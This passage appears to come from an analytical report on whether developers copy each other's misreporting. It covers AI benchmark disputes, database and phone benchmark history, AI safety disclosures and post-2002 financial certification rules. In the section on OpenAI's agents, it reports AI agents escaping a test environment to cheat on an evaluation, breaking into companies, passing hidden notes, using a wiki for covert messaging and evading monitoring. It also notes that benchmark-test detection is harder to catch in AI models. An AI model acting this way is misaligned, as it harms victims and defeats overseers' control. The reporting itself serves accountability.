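| Grok 3 mini | 82% | 90.8% |
| o3-mini-high | 86.6% | not in the chart |

When each model gets one attempt, OpenAI's model comes first. An OpenAI employee complained on X about the comparison, and Igor Babuschkin, one of xAI's founders, replied that xAI had followed OpenAI's own approach. He probably meant charts like those in OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs*, from September 2024, where solid bars show the score for one attempt and a shaded area above them shows the score for the most common of 64 answers.

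OpenAI used this kind of chart first, and xAI said it had copied the format. This is the best evidence of imitation among the 2025 cases. But OpenAI's charts compared its own models, while xAI added an unfair comparison between 64 attempts by its model and one by a competitor's model. xAI had also published its model's single-attempt scores, so a careful reader could find the problem.

Babuschkin gave his explanation only after the complaint, when blaming OpenAI was convenient. xAI would also have had a reason to choose this comparison even if OpenAI had never published such a chart, because it moved Grok from second place to first. Still, his reply fits the theory that a rival's conduct weakens the norm against exaggeration, because he treated what OpenAI did as a sufficient excuse.

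According to an article carried by Kowatek, someone else then redrew the chart with 64 attempts for nearly every model and thought Grok looked good on it. The article also quotes the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who pointed out that nobody knew how much computing power or money each model had needed for its best score.

### The Llama 4 that Meta didn't release

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a public ranking of AI models. A visitor types a question, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The votes give each model a score like a chess rating, so a model that leads another by 100 points should win about 64% of their contests.

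On April 5, 2025, Meta released its Llama 4 models. The launch text, which the programmer Simon Willison reproduced in *Llama 4*, said that "an experimental chat version" of one model, Maverick, had scored 1417 on LMArena. That score ranked second. Meta had released a different version for download, which ranked 32nd when LMArena added it a few days later, according to a post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

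Meta explained that it had tuned the experimental version for conversation. The heise online article *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that Arena had not specifically forbidden customized versions, and that Meta had labeled its entry "experimental" but had not said that its results didn't apply to the downloadable model. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena's organizers said on April 8 that Meta should have made this clearer and that they were changing their rules.

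Meta also faced a more serious accusation, that it had trained Llama 4 on the questions used to test it. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led Meta's work on generative AI, called this "simply not true", according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests*. In January 2026, Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the "results were fudged a little bit". According to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, he complained that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. This supports the earlier accusation but not the claim that Meta trained on test questions. LeCun was leaving to start a new company and was largely critical of Meta's AI work, but he was better placed to know than most outsiders.

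Nothing in this case suggests that Meta was imitating another developer. No earlier example has come to light of a developer submitting one model to Arena and releasing another, and Meta didn't cite one in its defense. The launch text compares Llama 4 with models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, so Meta clearly felt competition, but those models really were good.

### Choosing the best of 27

Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) argued that Arena had a wider problem. Developers could enter several unreleased versions of a model under false names, see the scores in private, then choose which version to release. Meta had tested 27 versions in the month before Llama 4. Singh and colleagues said that Google, OpenAI and Amazon had also benefited from extensive private testing.

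Testing many versions can inflate a score through luck alone. Suppose a developer enters 27 equally good versions, and each score is typically off by about 10 points because only a limited number of people have voted. The luckiest version will score about 20 points too high. If the developer releases that version and keeps its score, the ranking will overstate how good the model is.

LMArena disputed the size of this effect in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It said that the study's simulated gain of 100 points depended on an arbitrary assumption about how much scores vary. LMArena calculated that a developer that tested 50 versions with 3,000 votes each would gain about 11 points, or about 1.6 extra wins per 100 contests, and that even this gain would disappear as people voted on the released model. LMArena seems to be right about gains that come from luck. But the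 versions in a real test aren't equally good, so a developer can also use the test to find the one that voters like most, and new votes won't remove that advantage. Whether the advantage is misleading depends on whether readers take the ranking to measure what voters like or how capable the models are.

Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, a smaller developer that competes in the ranking, and Arena was defending its product, so both sides had an interest in the dispute. Arena said that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could test as many versions as it had room for. In its first reply, Arena stressed that it only published scores for released models. Willison thought this did not address the researchers' point. Meta, Google, OpenAI and Amazon did not immediately reply to TechCrunch.

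The simplest explanation here is a common cause. Arena's system rewarded testing many versions, so several developers could have started doing it independently. The study doesn't give the date each one started, so it can't show whether one followed another.

Cohere's experience shows how the practice could have spread. In November 2024 it asked the organizers why people were seeing its model so rarely, and learned from those discussions that some competitors were testing many versions privately. It later entered several private versions itself. Singh and colleagues say this was an experiment to measure the benefit, and they published the results. Another developer could have learned the same thing in the same way without disclosing it.

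Arena could probably find out whether that happened, because it knows when each developer first entered several versions at once. If many began soon after the study appeared, publicity about the practice would be a likely reason.

Arena has since tightened its rules. Its *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* policy requires a developer that wants a score listed before its model is generally available to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest it. Arena treats scores based on pre-release votes as preliminary. Developers may still test several versions privately.

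### Astra's changing scores

OpenAI's launch of GPT-6 Astra was the subject of a dispute in September 2026. The company published its announcement shortly after 2 p.m. on September 3, took it down, and restored it for most readers about two hours later. Emily Forlini of Fortune found that five of the scores had changed by then, by comparing copies of the page that the Internet Archive had saved that afternoon. The copies provided a dated record of corrections, which benchmark tables normally lack.

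The biggest change was in Astra's hallucination rate, or how often it made things up. The rate was 4.2% in the copy from 2:23 p.m. and 2% in the one from 5:20, according to IT之家's *OpenAI多次修改GPT-6 Astra基准测试数据，部分成绩一度大幅变化* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Fortune article. 新智元's *OpenAI GPT-6跑分作弊被抓包了* (2026), another Chinese report, says OpenAI later restored the original figure and had at one point lowered a mathematics score for Anthropic's Claude by almost 10 percentage points.

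OpenAI said that most scores vary by a few points depending on the exact version of the model and how the test is run, and that it had corrected the numbers to give its best estimate. Forlini (2026), *A string of controversies hits OpenAI, Anthropic*, reports that the company also called such changes routine and said that some of them made Astra look worse. The hallucination rate of OpenAI's older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, fell from 12.2% to 9.4% at the same time, which suggests a change in the test or how OpenAI ran it, rather than an attempt to improve Astra's number alone. The Claude score raises a different problem, which is that a developer testing its rivals' models has little reason to look for the settings that suit them best.

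There was also a disagreement about ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games. The opening summary of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives a score of 99.9%. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, reported that ARC Prize, the organization that runs the benchmark, got 99.9% with OpenAI's harness but only 62.7% with its own. A harness is the software around a model that, for example, gives it tools or keeps track of what it has tried. The higher score is useful to a customer who will use OpenAI's harness, but it can't fairly be compared with another model's score in ARC Prize's standard harness.

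Like the Grok 3 chart, OpenAI's comparison uses results from different setups. Developers may have picked up this habit from one another, or it may just be an easy way to look better when nobody requires a standard setup. OpenAI didn't cite a competitor's example, and the published accounts give no reason to think it was following one.

### How database companies agreed to be audited

In the 1980s, companies that sold database systems advertised how many bank transactions their products could handle per second. Many used a test called TP1, which left out the network and the time customers take to type, so the results were higher than a bank would get in practice. In 1985, the computer scientist Jim Gray and colleagues proposed a more realistic test, DebitCredit. But nobody supervised how companies ran it, and according to Kim Shanley's *History and Overview of the TPC* (1998), they often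 dropped its most demanding requirements and published the results.

Gray later described how these "benchmark wars" escalated. A company that lost a comparison would bring in better specialists to tune its system and publish a higher number. The winner would then do the same. The numbers could all be true and still mislead customers, who didn't have such specialists. Each company was responding directly to the other's latest result, which is much closer to contagion than two companies reacting to the same slump.

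In 1988, the industry analyst Omri Serlin persuaded eight companies to form the Transaction Processing Performance Council. The council wrote detailed tests and made companies publish a full report of how they had run them and the price of the system. Competitors could challenge these reports. The council at first only recommended independent audits, but later required them.

In 1993, a consulting firm accused Oracle of adding a feature to its database just to raise its score. Oracle replied that it had followed the rules as written. Meta's defenders could say much the same of Llama 4. The council later changed its rules to prohibit features added just to raise scores. It could also punish members, and in 2009 it fined Oracle $10,000 for advertising a result it hadn't yet submitted.

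The fine was trivial for a company of Oracle's size, so fear of it can't explain why companies stayed honest. More likely, they accepted the rules because each was tired of the others' exaggerations and customers had begun to ask for the council's numbers. An agreement that binds every company also avoids the underspending on prevention in Gao and Zhang's model. The council's reports gave each system's price along with its speed, so a similar report on Grok 3 would have answered Lambert's question.

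AI benchmarks would be harder to standardize than tests of bank transactions. Bank transactions changed little from year to year, so one test could last for years, but AI models can master a new benchmark within months. A six-month audit would often be out of date before it was finished.

### Phones that recognized a test

In July 2013, the review site AnandTech reported that Samsung's Galaxy S4 let its graphics chip run faster in certain benchmark apps than in ordinary games. Samsung denied trying to inflate its scores. By October, AnandTech had found that HTC, LG and Asus had also sold devices that sped up when they detected a benchmark, but that Apple and Motorola had not. The gains were mostly under 10%.

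Several phone companies inflated their scores at the same time, but the start dates are missing here too, so it is unclear whether they copied one another. They were selling similar phones to buyers who read the same reviews, and the trick was easy to invent, so each could have come up with it independently. The gains were small enough to matter only in a close contest, where one company's inflated score should put the most pressure on another.

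Outside testers curbed the practice fairly quickly. Some renamed the benchmark apps so that phones couldn't recognize them, which exposed the trick and made it useless. In November 2013 Futuremark, which made a popular benchmark, removed Samsung and HTC phones from its rankings. Samsung dropped the practice in a software update a few months later.

That didn't last, and in 2018 AnandTech caught Huawei doing something similar. Wang Chenglu, a Huawei software executive, told the site that other companies got high scores this way and Huawei couldn't stay silent. Wang's explanation, like Babuschkin's reply to OpenAI, is an excuse made after getting caught, but an executive would also say this if the misreporting had spread from a competitor.

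The phone makers had no council and no compulsory audits, but reviewers could buy the phones and run their own tests, which was enough as long as they kept testing. Outsiders can also test an AI model once it is on sale, though a model that behaves differently when it detects a test is harder to catch than a phone that checks the name of an app.

### Claims that outsiders can check

In Gao and Zhang's model, independent testing reduces the pressure to match a rival's exaggeration, and many claims about AI are now easy to test. After the dispute over Grok 3, for example, people could judge xAI's next major model, Grok 4, without relying on the company's charts. *Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities*, by the research organization Epoch AI, used independent testers' results on several mathematics competitions. Grok 4 scored 88%, compared with 85% for the best earlier models, and Epoch AI called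 this a small step forward.

Mathematical proofs leave even less room for exaggeration. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and published a proof that a computer can check line by line. In the dispute over credit that followed, Forlini reports, two mathematicians who had been working on the problem with OpenAI's software accused the company of using their work, which it denied. Checking the proof can't settle that dispute. It also can't show how much people helped, how many other problems the agents failed to solve or what the attempt cost, so a developer could still exaggerate on those points.

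In April 2026, Anthropic restricted access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, saying that it was exceptionally good at hacking. Many people suspected this was hype. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, Epoch AI's review of the public evidence that June, found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the existing trend, but it was unclear how much better Mythos was in practice at finding them. A competitor could have responded with a claim of its own in the two months between the announcement and the review.

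Company leaders' predictions have held up fairly well too. Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). He found that leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic, but most other groups had underestimated progress, and professional forecasters and the public were furthest off. If developers had been pushing each other to exaggerate more and more about the future, their forecasts should have missed by more.

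That is evidence against a general spiral of hype, but it is weaker evidence about misleading charts, because a forecast about the whole industry can be accurate even while a developer misdescribes its own product. Rapid progress can also hide an exaggeration. If a developer exaggerates what its model can do in March, its next model may be able to do it by September. By then, the customer has already bought the first model, and any rival that exaggerated its own results to keep up has already published them.

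## Could overstated safety claims spread in the same way?

They could, and outsiders would find them harder to notice than misreported benchmark scores. By December 2026, outside reviewers had found that one developer's risk report understated how fast AI was speeding up its research. Developers had also disclosed some incidents months late and published some system cards weeks after releasing the models. But there is no clear case of a developer overstating its safety because a rival had done so.

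### Why safety claims are harder to check than scores

Readers can rank a model that scores 73% on a benchmark above one that scores 71%, but they can't compare one developer's "low" risk with another's "very low" in the same way, because each developer decides what the words mean. This makes overstated safety claims easy to imitate. A developer that wants to match a rival's benchmark score has to get the extra points somehow, but it can match a rival's "low" just by writing the word. Readers also can't correct for exaggeration when they don't know its size, which helps manipulation spread in Gao and Zhang's model. However, the lack of a common unit also removes some of the pressure to exaggerate, because no developer can lose first place without a ranking.

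Most of the evidence for a developer's safety claims is internal, so rivals find exaggeration as hard to detect as the public does. A developer that can't tell a rival is exaggerating can't copy how it does so or use it as an excuse. But it may still feel pressure to match a safety record that it believes is real, much as AT&T and Sprint tried to match WorldCom.

Failures may also surface long after the claim. Suppose a safeguard fails in one conversation out of 10,000, and the developer tests it on 1,000 conversations. The test has about a 90% chance of finding no failures, in which case the developer can honestly report that it found none. After release, 10 million conversations would produce about 1,000 failures. A dishonest developer gains from the same delay. Its rivals see it benefit from the exaggeration long before they see it suffer any consequences, which makes imitation more tempting.

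In one example, a gap in Anthropic's safeguards against biological weapons became public after 15 months. Anthropic uses filters called classifiers to stop its models from helping anyone build such a weapon, and first released models with them in May 2025. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the filters did not run on contractors' conversations until April 2026. Anthropic disclosed this itself in August 2026. The disclosure resembles a restatement because it gives both a start date and an announcement date. Whether the earlier silence was misreporting depends on what Anthropic had led readers to believe about contractors' conversations and when it learned of the gap.

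### Anthropic's August risk report

The strongest evidence of a misleading safety document concerns how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. In its risk report of August 14, 2026, the company said AI was making this work significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, also read a private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and called it more likely too high than too low, but conceded that the overall figure was plausibly above two.

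The number matters because Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), has a threshold at two. The company crosses it if it observes or expects AI progress at double the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and if automation is plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the doubling. Anthropic's commitments above the threshold include keeping logs of all critical AI development and having at least one disinterested outside expert review its risk reports.

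METR calculated that one of the leading indicators in the private report implied an acceleration of 1.97 times. At that rate, a year of work produces as much progress as 23.6 months did before, compared with 24 months at the threshold. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two", and concluded that the report had understated the acceleration. However, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low. METR thought it only "plausible" that they had already crossed the threshold.

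The public wording affected what readers believed. On the day the report came out, Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported to investors that the company did not yet believe its research was moving twice as fast. *AI hallucinating misleading information*, a post on the forum LessWrong, said that progress did not meet the framework's definition of a doubling.

Among the categories of misreporting, this case is closest to an omission. The public statement matched Anthropic's central estimate but left out the company's view that the true figure could plausibly be above two. Nobody has shown that Anthropic meant to mislead. Staying below the threshold spared it some extra duties, which is a possible motive. But the private report described the estimate as probably too high, which suggests that Anthropic's staff may simply have believed the lower number.

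Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that when overall progress speeds up by a factor of around two, a small difference in that factor can mean a lot. Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity. Progress comes from using more computing power and from finding better methods. If computing power grows no faster than before, methods have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better methods also takes computing power for experiments, so in Cotra's simple model researchers have to work four to nine times as fast. Cotra raises this to about ten because good ideas get harder to find. On these assumptions, a reader who took "less than two" to mean a modest change would have been badly wrong.

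METR published a broader study on the same day, November 5. It estimated that by October, Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR said that 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate would not have surprised it. On Anthropic's combined index of benchmark results, the rate of improvement rose 1.9-fold, but other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. The estimate is for October, so it can't show what Anthropic should have written in August.

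Readers can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety framework, replied on X that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He wrote that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much". According to Brinsa, McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them as protecting commercially sensitive details.

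Cotra noted that in the first week of November, Anthropic said in its securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 6, Cotra argued that the company had already crossed it. In an amended filing on November 10, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

The episode also shows that what reviewers find depends heavily on what they can see. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes had reviewed another part of the August report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). They worked only from the company's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". The reviewers who found the understatement had also seen internal data and spoken to staff.

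Nothing suggests that Anthropic chose its wording because of another developer's report. But competition did affect what the public could see, since Anthropic withheld evidence to avoid helping rivals. If other developers reason the same way, competition will lead them all to leave the most informative evidence out of their safety reports, even if none of them copies another.

### What OpenAI disclosed about its agents

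An AI agent is a model that carries out tasks with some independence, for example by running programs or using websites. In July 2026, Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, disclosed that an autonomous agent had attacked it. OpenAI then said its own models were responsible. The models had escaped from a test environment to cheat on an internal evaluation.

More came out over the following weeks. Gioino (2026) recounts in *'We can't trust them completely'* that the agents had also breached a second company and had passed notes to one another for months beforehand. OpenAI said that its safeguards were "intentionally not enabled" during the test. Its August technical report showed that its monitoring had failed to flag the agents' activity. In September, OpenAI disclosed another escape and paused training for the second time in three months.

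OpenAI's earlier assurances were narrower than many readers probably realized. In its Preparedness Framework, updated in April 2025, the company promised to have sufficient safeguards before deploying a model with "high" capability in a dangerous area. It required safeguards during development only for the next level, "critical". So testing a model with some safeguards switched off didn't necessarily break the promise, but a customer who read about those safeguards could easily have assumed they were always on.

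Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, said that, judging from the incidents, the tests developers publish before a release may "not have been representative" of how they have actually used the model. A system card can accurately describe a model with its safeguards on, while the developer's staff use the same model with them off.

An incident that OpenAI didn't disclose is better evidence of misreporting. In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki and used it to send each other messages. OpenAI confirmed that it had known about this and not reported it, according to Forlini. By mid-October the company had published 19 cases of misbehavior by its agents, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026). Someone who read only OpenAI's public statements in early July would have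 had a much more favorable view of its agents' behavior than the company's own staff did.

Outsiders later learned that OpenAI's monitoring also had weaknesses. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent three weeks testing the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. Bot Mutiny reports that they found vulnerabilities in the system as it was on and before July 21. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected its working systems, but METR has not verified this.

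Anthropic had a similar problem. During tests of their hacking ability, its Claude models broke into three companies while running without the safety monitoring the company uses on public versions. The two problems seem to have a common cause. Developers who want to find out the most a model can do have a reason to switch off the safeguards that would make it refuse, and two developers could decide to do this independently.

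### Late and missing system cards

In 2023, seven large developers, including Google and OpenAI, promised the White House that they would publish reports on their significant new models. The best-known lapses in keeping that promise came in 2025.

| Model | Release | System card | Company's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's deep research | February 2025 | About three weeks later | Published when more customers got access |
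| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | About three weeks later | The first release was "experimental" |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | None | Not a frontier model, so it needed no card |
| xAI's Grok 4 | July 2025 | About six weeks later | An adviser said xAI had tested for dangerous abilities |

A late card can leave customers thinking that a model has passed tests whose results would worry them, but it is not an overstated safety claim. The xAI case comes closest to one, because for six weeks people had no test results, only the adviser's word that the company had tested the model.

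The late and missing system cards seem more likely to have a common cause than to result from imitation. Several developers were releasing models in quick succession that spring, and writing a system card takes time. The companies also gave different explanations, and none of them pointed to a rival, whereas xAI did over its benchmark chart and Huawei did over its phones. The order of events would still allow imitation. OpenAI waited three weeks to publish a card, a month later Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without one, and neither had faced any serious penalty by the time xAI released Grok 4.

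Other evidence counts against a general collapse in standards. OpenAI published a system card with its o3 model two days after releasing GPT-4.1 without one. Anthropic published one with Claude Opus 4 in May. When xAI released Grok 4 without a card, safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticized it, and xAI published a card the following month. Criticism from competitors can discourage misreporting if developers care what their peers think.

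A better test would be whether a developer began publishing later after a rival's delay went unpunished, without having sped up its own model releases, but four cases are far too few to test this.

Indexes can compare disclosure across many developers, but they don't measure honesty. The *Foundation Model Transparency Index* scores developers on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose, including their training data, computing power and safety tests. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in the December 2025 edition, though part of the fall may come from changes to the questions and the list of companies. Developers get credit for publishing information whether or not it is accurate, so a developer could raise its score with an exaggerated safety report.

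The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, collects evidence for its *AI Safety Index* from public documents and company surveys, and a panel of outside experts grades each developer. In the December 2025 edition, none of the eight developers got better than a C+. The experts can consider quality as well as openness, but they too rely largely on what companies choose to reveal. Neither index shows whether developers are copying one another or facing the same pressures.

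### Clauses that depend on what rivals do

In its safety framework of April 2025, OpenAI says that it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It says that it would first confirm that the danger had changed, and it promises to acknowledge any adjustment publicly and to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

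Anthropic's policy separates what the company plans to do regardless of competitors from a stricter set of recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following unilaterally. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic does commit to following the recommendations if it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. It also promises to match competitors' safeguards if they are more effective and cost about the same. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that in the February 2026 version, the company dropped an earlier commitment to pause but did not lower any existing safeguards.

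A rival's misleading report could affect these clauses in several ways. These are inferences from the wording, and no developer is known to have invoked a clause because of a false report.

| What the rival misreports | Likely effect on OpenAI's clause | Likely effect on Anthropic's policy |
|---|---|---|
| It claims safeguards that it doesn't have | Blocks the clause, because the rival seems to have comparable safeguards | Could lead Anthropic to follow the stricter recommendations, or to match safeguards that don't exist |
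| It exaggerates the abilities of a model with weak safeguards | Could trigger the clause, if OpenAI believes the model is dangerous | Makes Anthropic less likely to follow the stricter recommendations |

A developer that overstates its safeguards could cause rivals to keep or even strengthen theirs, but those rivals might weaken them once the truth emerged. Suppose developer A claims to have strong protection against the theft of its models, and developer B spends $200 million to match it. If a leak a year later shows that A never had that protection, B could point to A's weak safeguards as a reason to relax its own.

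If B announces the change, it becomes less safe but doesn't misreport anything. If it relaxes its safeguards quietly and leaves the old description on its website, A's false claim has led B to make one too. OpenAI has promised to acknowledge any such change publicly, which would prevent this if it keeps the promise.

The clauses may also have spread. Anthropic published the first version of its policy in September 2023. Anthropic's Holden Karnofsky writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the policy has always warned that the company might revise key commitments if other developers didn't follow similar ones. OpenAI added its clause later, so it could have copied the idea. But any company worried about falling behind could think of the same exception, and the two companies worded theirs differently.

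### The charge that developers exaggerate danger

Some critics think that developers misreport in the opposite direction, by making their models sound more dangerous than they are. The chief executive of Domyn, an Italian AI company, made this accusation in an interview with Axios in September 2026. A developer could have commercial reasons to do this. A model that sounds dangerous also sounds powerful, which may impress investors, and alarming claims could encourage rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow. Domyn competes for some of the same customers, so its chief executive has a commercial interest too.

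This kind of exaggeration could spread in the same ways as inflated scores. If one developer says its new model is too dangerous to release, a rival that calls its own model harmless may seem less advanced.

People who have worked inside the companies reply that the fears are sincere. Jacob Coxon, who was a researcher at Anthropic for three years, wrote in a September post that the developers' staff "earnestly believe" AI could kill everyone before the decade is over. Coxon added, "This is not a marketing stunt." Forlini reports that Coxon also accused Anthropic and OpenAI of moving too fast, so the post is unlikely to be advertising for either company.

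Coxon's account is evidence of what employees believe, but they could be sincere and still be wrong. The findings on research speed are a better test of accuracy because outsiders examined Anthropic's internal data. If the company had wanted to exaggerate how fast and dangerous AI was becoming, it could have written in August that its research was moving about twice as fast. Instead, it chose a description that suggested a smaller speedup, and METR criticized it for understating the acceleration.

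Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's staff had also not predicted the substantial acceleration they found, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Mowshowitz thinks outsiders should have taken employees more seriously when they said, as they had for some time, that what they saw inside the companies was alarming. This supports the companies' claims about the pace of research, though it doesn't show that their predictions of catastrophe are right.

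A developer can also exaggerate one danger while playing down another. Warning about what AI in general may do in a few years tends to make a company look important, while admitting that its own filters didn't run for eleven months makes it look careless. Evidence that a developer is sincere in its general warnings therefore doesn't show that it is candid about its own failures.

### Can candor spread?

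If developers copy each other's exaggerations, they may also copy each other's openness. Anthropic published a safety framework in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar documents in December 2023 and May 2024. Governments were asking for such documents at the same time, so imitation is only part of the explanation.

The incidents of summer 2026 are a more direct test. OpenAI acknowledged its part in the Hugging Face attack on July 21. About ten days later, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had broken into three companies. It had found these cases in a review of 141,006 test runs, according to a letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress. The timing suggests that the OpenAI incident prompted Anthropic to look, or at least to publish. That would be a useful kind of influence between developers, although Anthropic may also have feared that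 one of the three companies would go public first.

OpenAI knew about the agents on the German wiki but said nothing about them until Reuters reported the story in September, more than a month after Anthropic's disclosure. It then published many more cases. Pressure from victims and journalists therefore explains OpenAI's disclosures at least as well as Anthropic's example does.

In theory, one developer's openness can make silence more damaging to other developers' reputations. If developer A admits that its agents escaped during testing, and developer B uses similar models and methods, readers will suspect that B has had escapes too. Saying nothing will no longer protect B's reputation, so B may as well publish what it knows. But if readers punish A for the admission and ignore B, other developers will learn to keep quiet.

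Anthropic's disclosures drew both praise and criticism. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz praised the company for revealing alarming things that it didn't have to disclose. He thought moderately better of it as a result, assuming it was not "silently omitting the worst of it". The letter from Representative Casar's office complained that Anthropic had not fully answered earlier questions, including which models and what period its review covered, and whether the three incidents were the only ones.

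Companies can reduce the risk of going first by disclosing together. In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in an assessment of whether AI agents used inside the companies could escape control. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* says that, except where it notes otherwise, the companies withheld nothing important to its conclusions. Because all four took part, none had to admit weaknesses while its main rivals stayed silent. The database companies did something similar when they all accepted the same audits.

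Candor also includes correcting published reports. In May 2026, METR (2026) published two versions of its review of Anthropic's February risk report. The second accounted for changes METR expected Anthropic to make. METR said it would publish a further review if the public version contained other changes that affected its opinion. If other developers adopted this practice, safety reports would have something like restatements, and researchers could begin to record when each misleading statement first appeared and when the developer corrected it.

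## Did signed certifications and internal-control rules check misreporting in finance?

American companies' accounts probably became more reliable for some years after 2002, and the rules on internal controls are the best-supported partial explanation. The evidence that executives' signed certifications helped is weaker. Hardly anyone has tested whether these rules stopped misreporting from spreading between firms.

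### What executives had to sign

On June 27, 2002, two days after WorldCom admitted its accounting errors, the SEC issued its *Order Requiring the Filing of Sworn Statements*. The order required the chief executive and the chief financial officer of each company with annual revenue above $1.2 billion to make separate statements under oath. Each had to swear that the company's latest reports were, in the SEC's words, "materially truthful and complete", or explain under oath why they couldn't. They also had to state whether the board's audit committee had reviewed the statement.

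Griffin and Lont (2003), in *Taking the Oath*, count 947 companies under the order, 695 of which had to file by August 14. Of these, 631 filed on time, but only 334 statements fully met the requirements by the end of the next day.

By then Congress had passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which made certification permanent and extended it to all companies that file reports with the SEC.

| Section | Who is responsible | What they must do | Knowledge or fault |
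|---|---|---|---|
| 302 | Chief executive and chief financial officer | Certify in each quarterly and annual report that it has no material misstatement or omission, that they have evaluated the company's controls, and that they have told the audit committee about serious weaknesses | The statement about the report's accuracy covers only what the signer knows |
| 906 | The same two executives | Certify that the report complies with securities law and fairly presents the company's finances | Prosecutors must prove that the signer knew the report fell short. The maximum sentence is 10 years, or 20 if the false certification was willful |
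| 404 | Management and, at larger companies, an outside auditor | Assess the controls over financial reporting every year | None, because this is a duty to assess and disclose |
| 304 | The same two executives | Repay bonuses and profits from selling shares in the year after a false report, if misconduct leads to a restatement | Someone must have committed misconduct, but not necessarily the executive who pays |

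A 1977 law already required companies to have good controls, as Coates and Srinivasan (2014) point out in *SOX after Ten Years*, a review of more than 120 studies. Section 404 instead makes companies disclose weaknesses in their controls, and relies on investors and the threat of lawsuits to get them fixed. Of 733 companies that disclosed a serious weakness in the three years to 2006, 59% had fixed it within a year, but 30% still had it after three years.

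The knowledge requirement can make a false certification hard to punish. The SEC alleged that Richard Scrushy, the chief executive of the hospital company HealthSouth, swore in August 2002 to accounts that he knew were false. All five of HealthSouth's former finance chiefs pleaded guilty to taking part in the fraud. The oath gave prosecutors an extra charge against one of them, Weston Smith, who admitted certifying false accounts. Scrushy's lawyers argued that his subordinates had hidden the fraud from him, and a jury acquitted him in 2005.

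### Did the signatures reassure investors?

Most research on the 2002 oaths is about whether they moved share prices. Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem (2007), in *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?*, studied 688 companies with the August deadline. They found that it was a "non-event" both for companies that certified and for those that didn't. The companies that missed the deadline were either bankrupt or in well-publicized accounting trouble, so investors learned little from the missing signature. Haslem told Yeager (2007), in *FSU researcher*, that the market "had already sorted out which were good or bad".

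An average price change can hide reactions in opposite directions. If one company's shares rise 2% because investors trust its accounts more, and another's fall 2% because investors fear the cost of the new rules, the average change is zero. Griffin and Lont therefore measured the size of price movements, regardless of direction. They found unusually large movements when the SEC issued its order, when Congress passed the Act and when companies filed their first certifications. They compared each company with itself in earlier years and allowed for earnings announcements, which they say Bhattacharya and colleagues failed to do.

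But larger price movements don't mean investors trusted the accounts more. In a letter to the SEC, Griffin attributed the movements to uncertainty, and possibly confusion, about what certification would cost. WorldCom's admission may also explain some of the movement around the date of the order.

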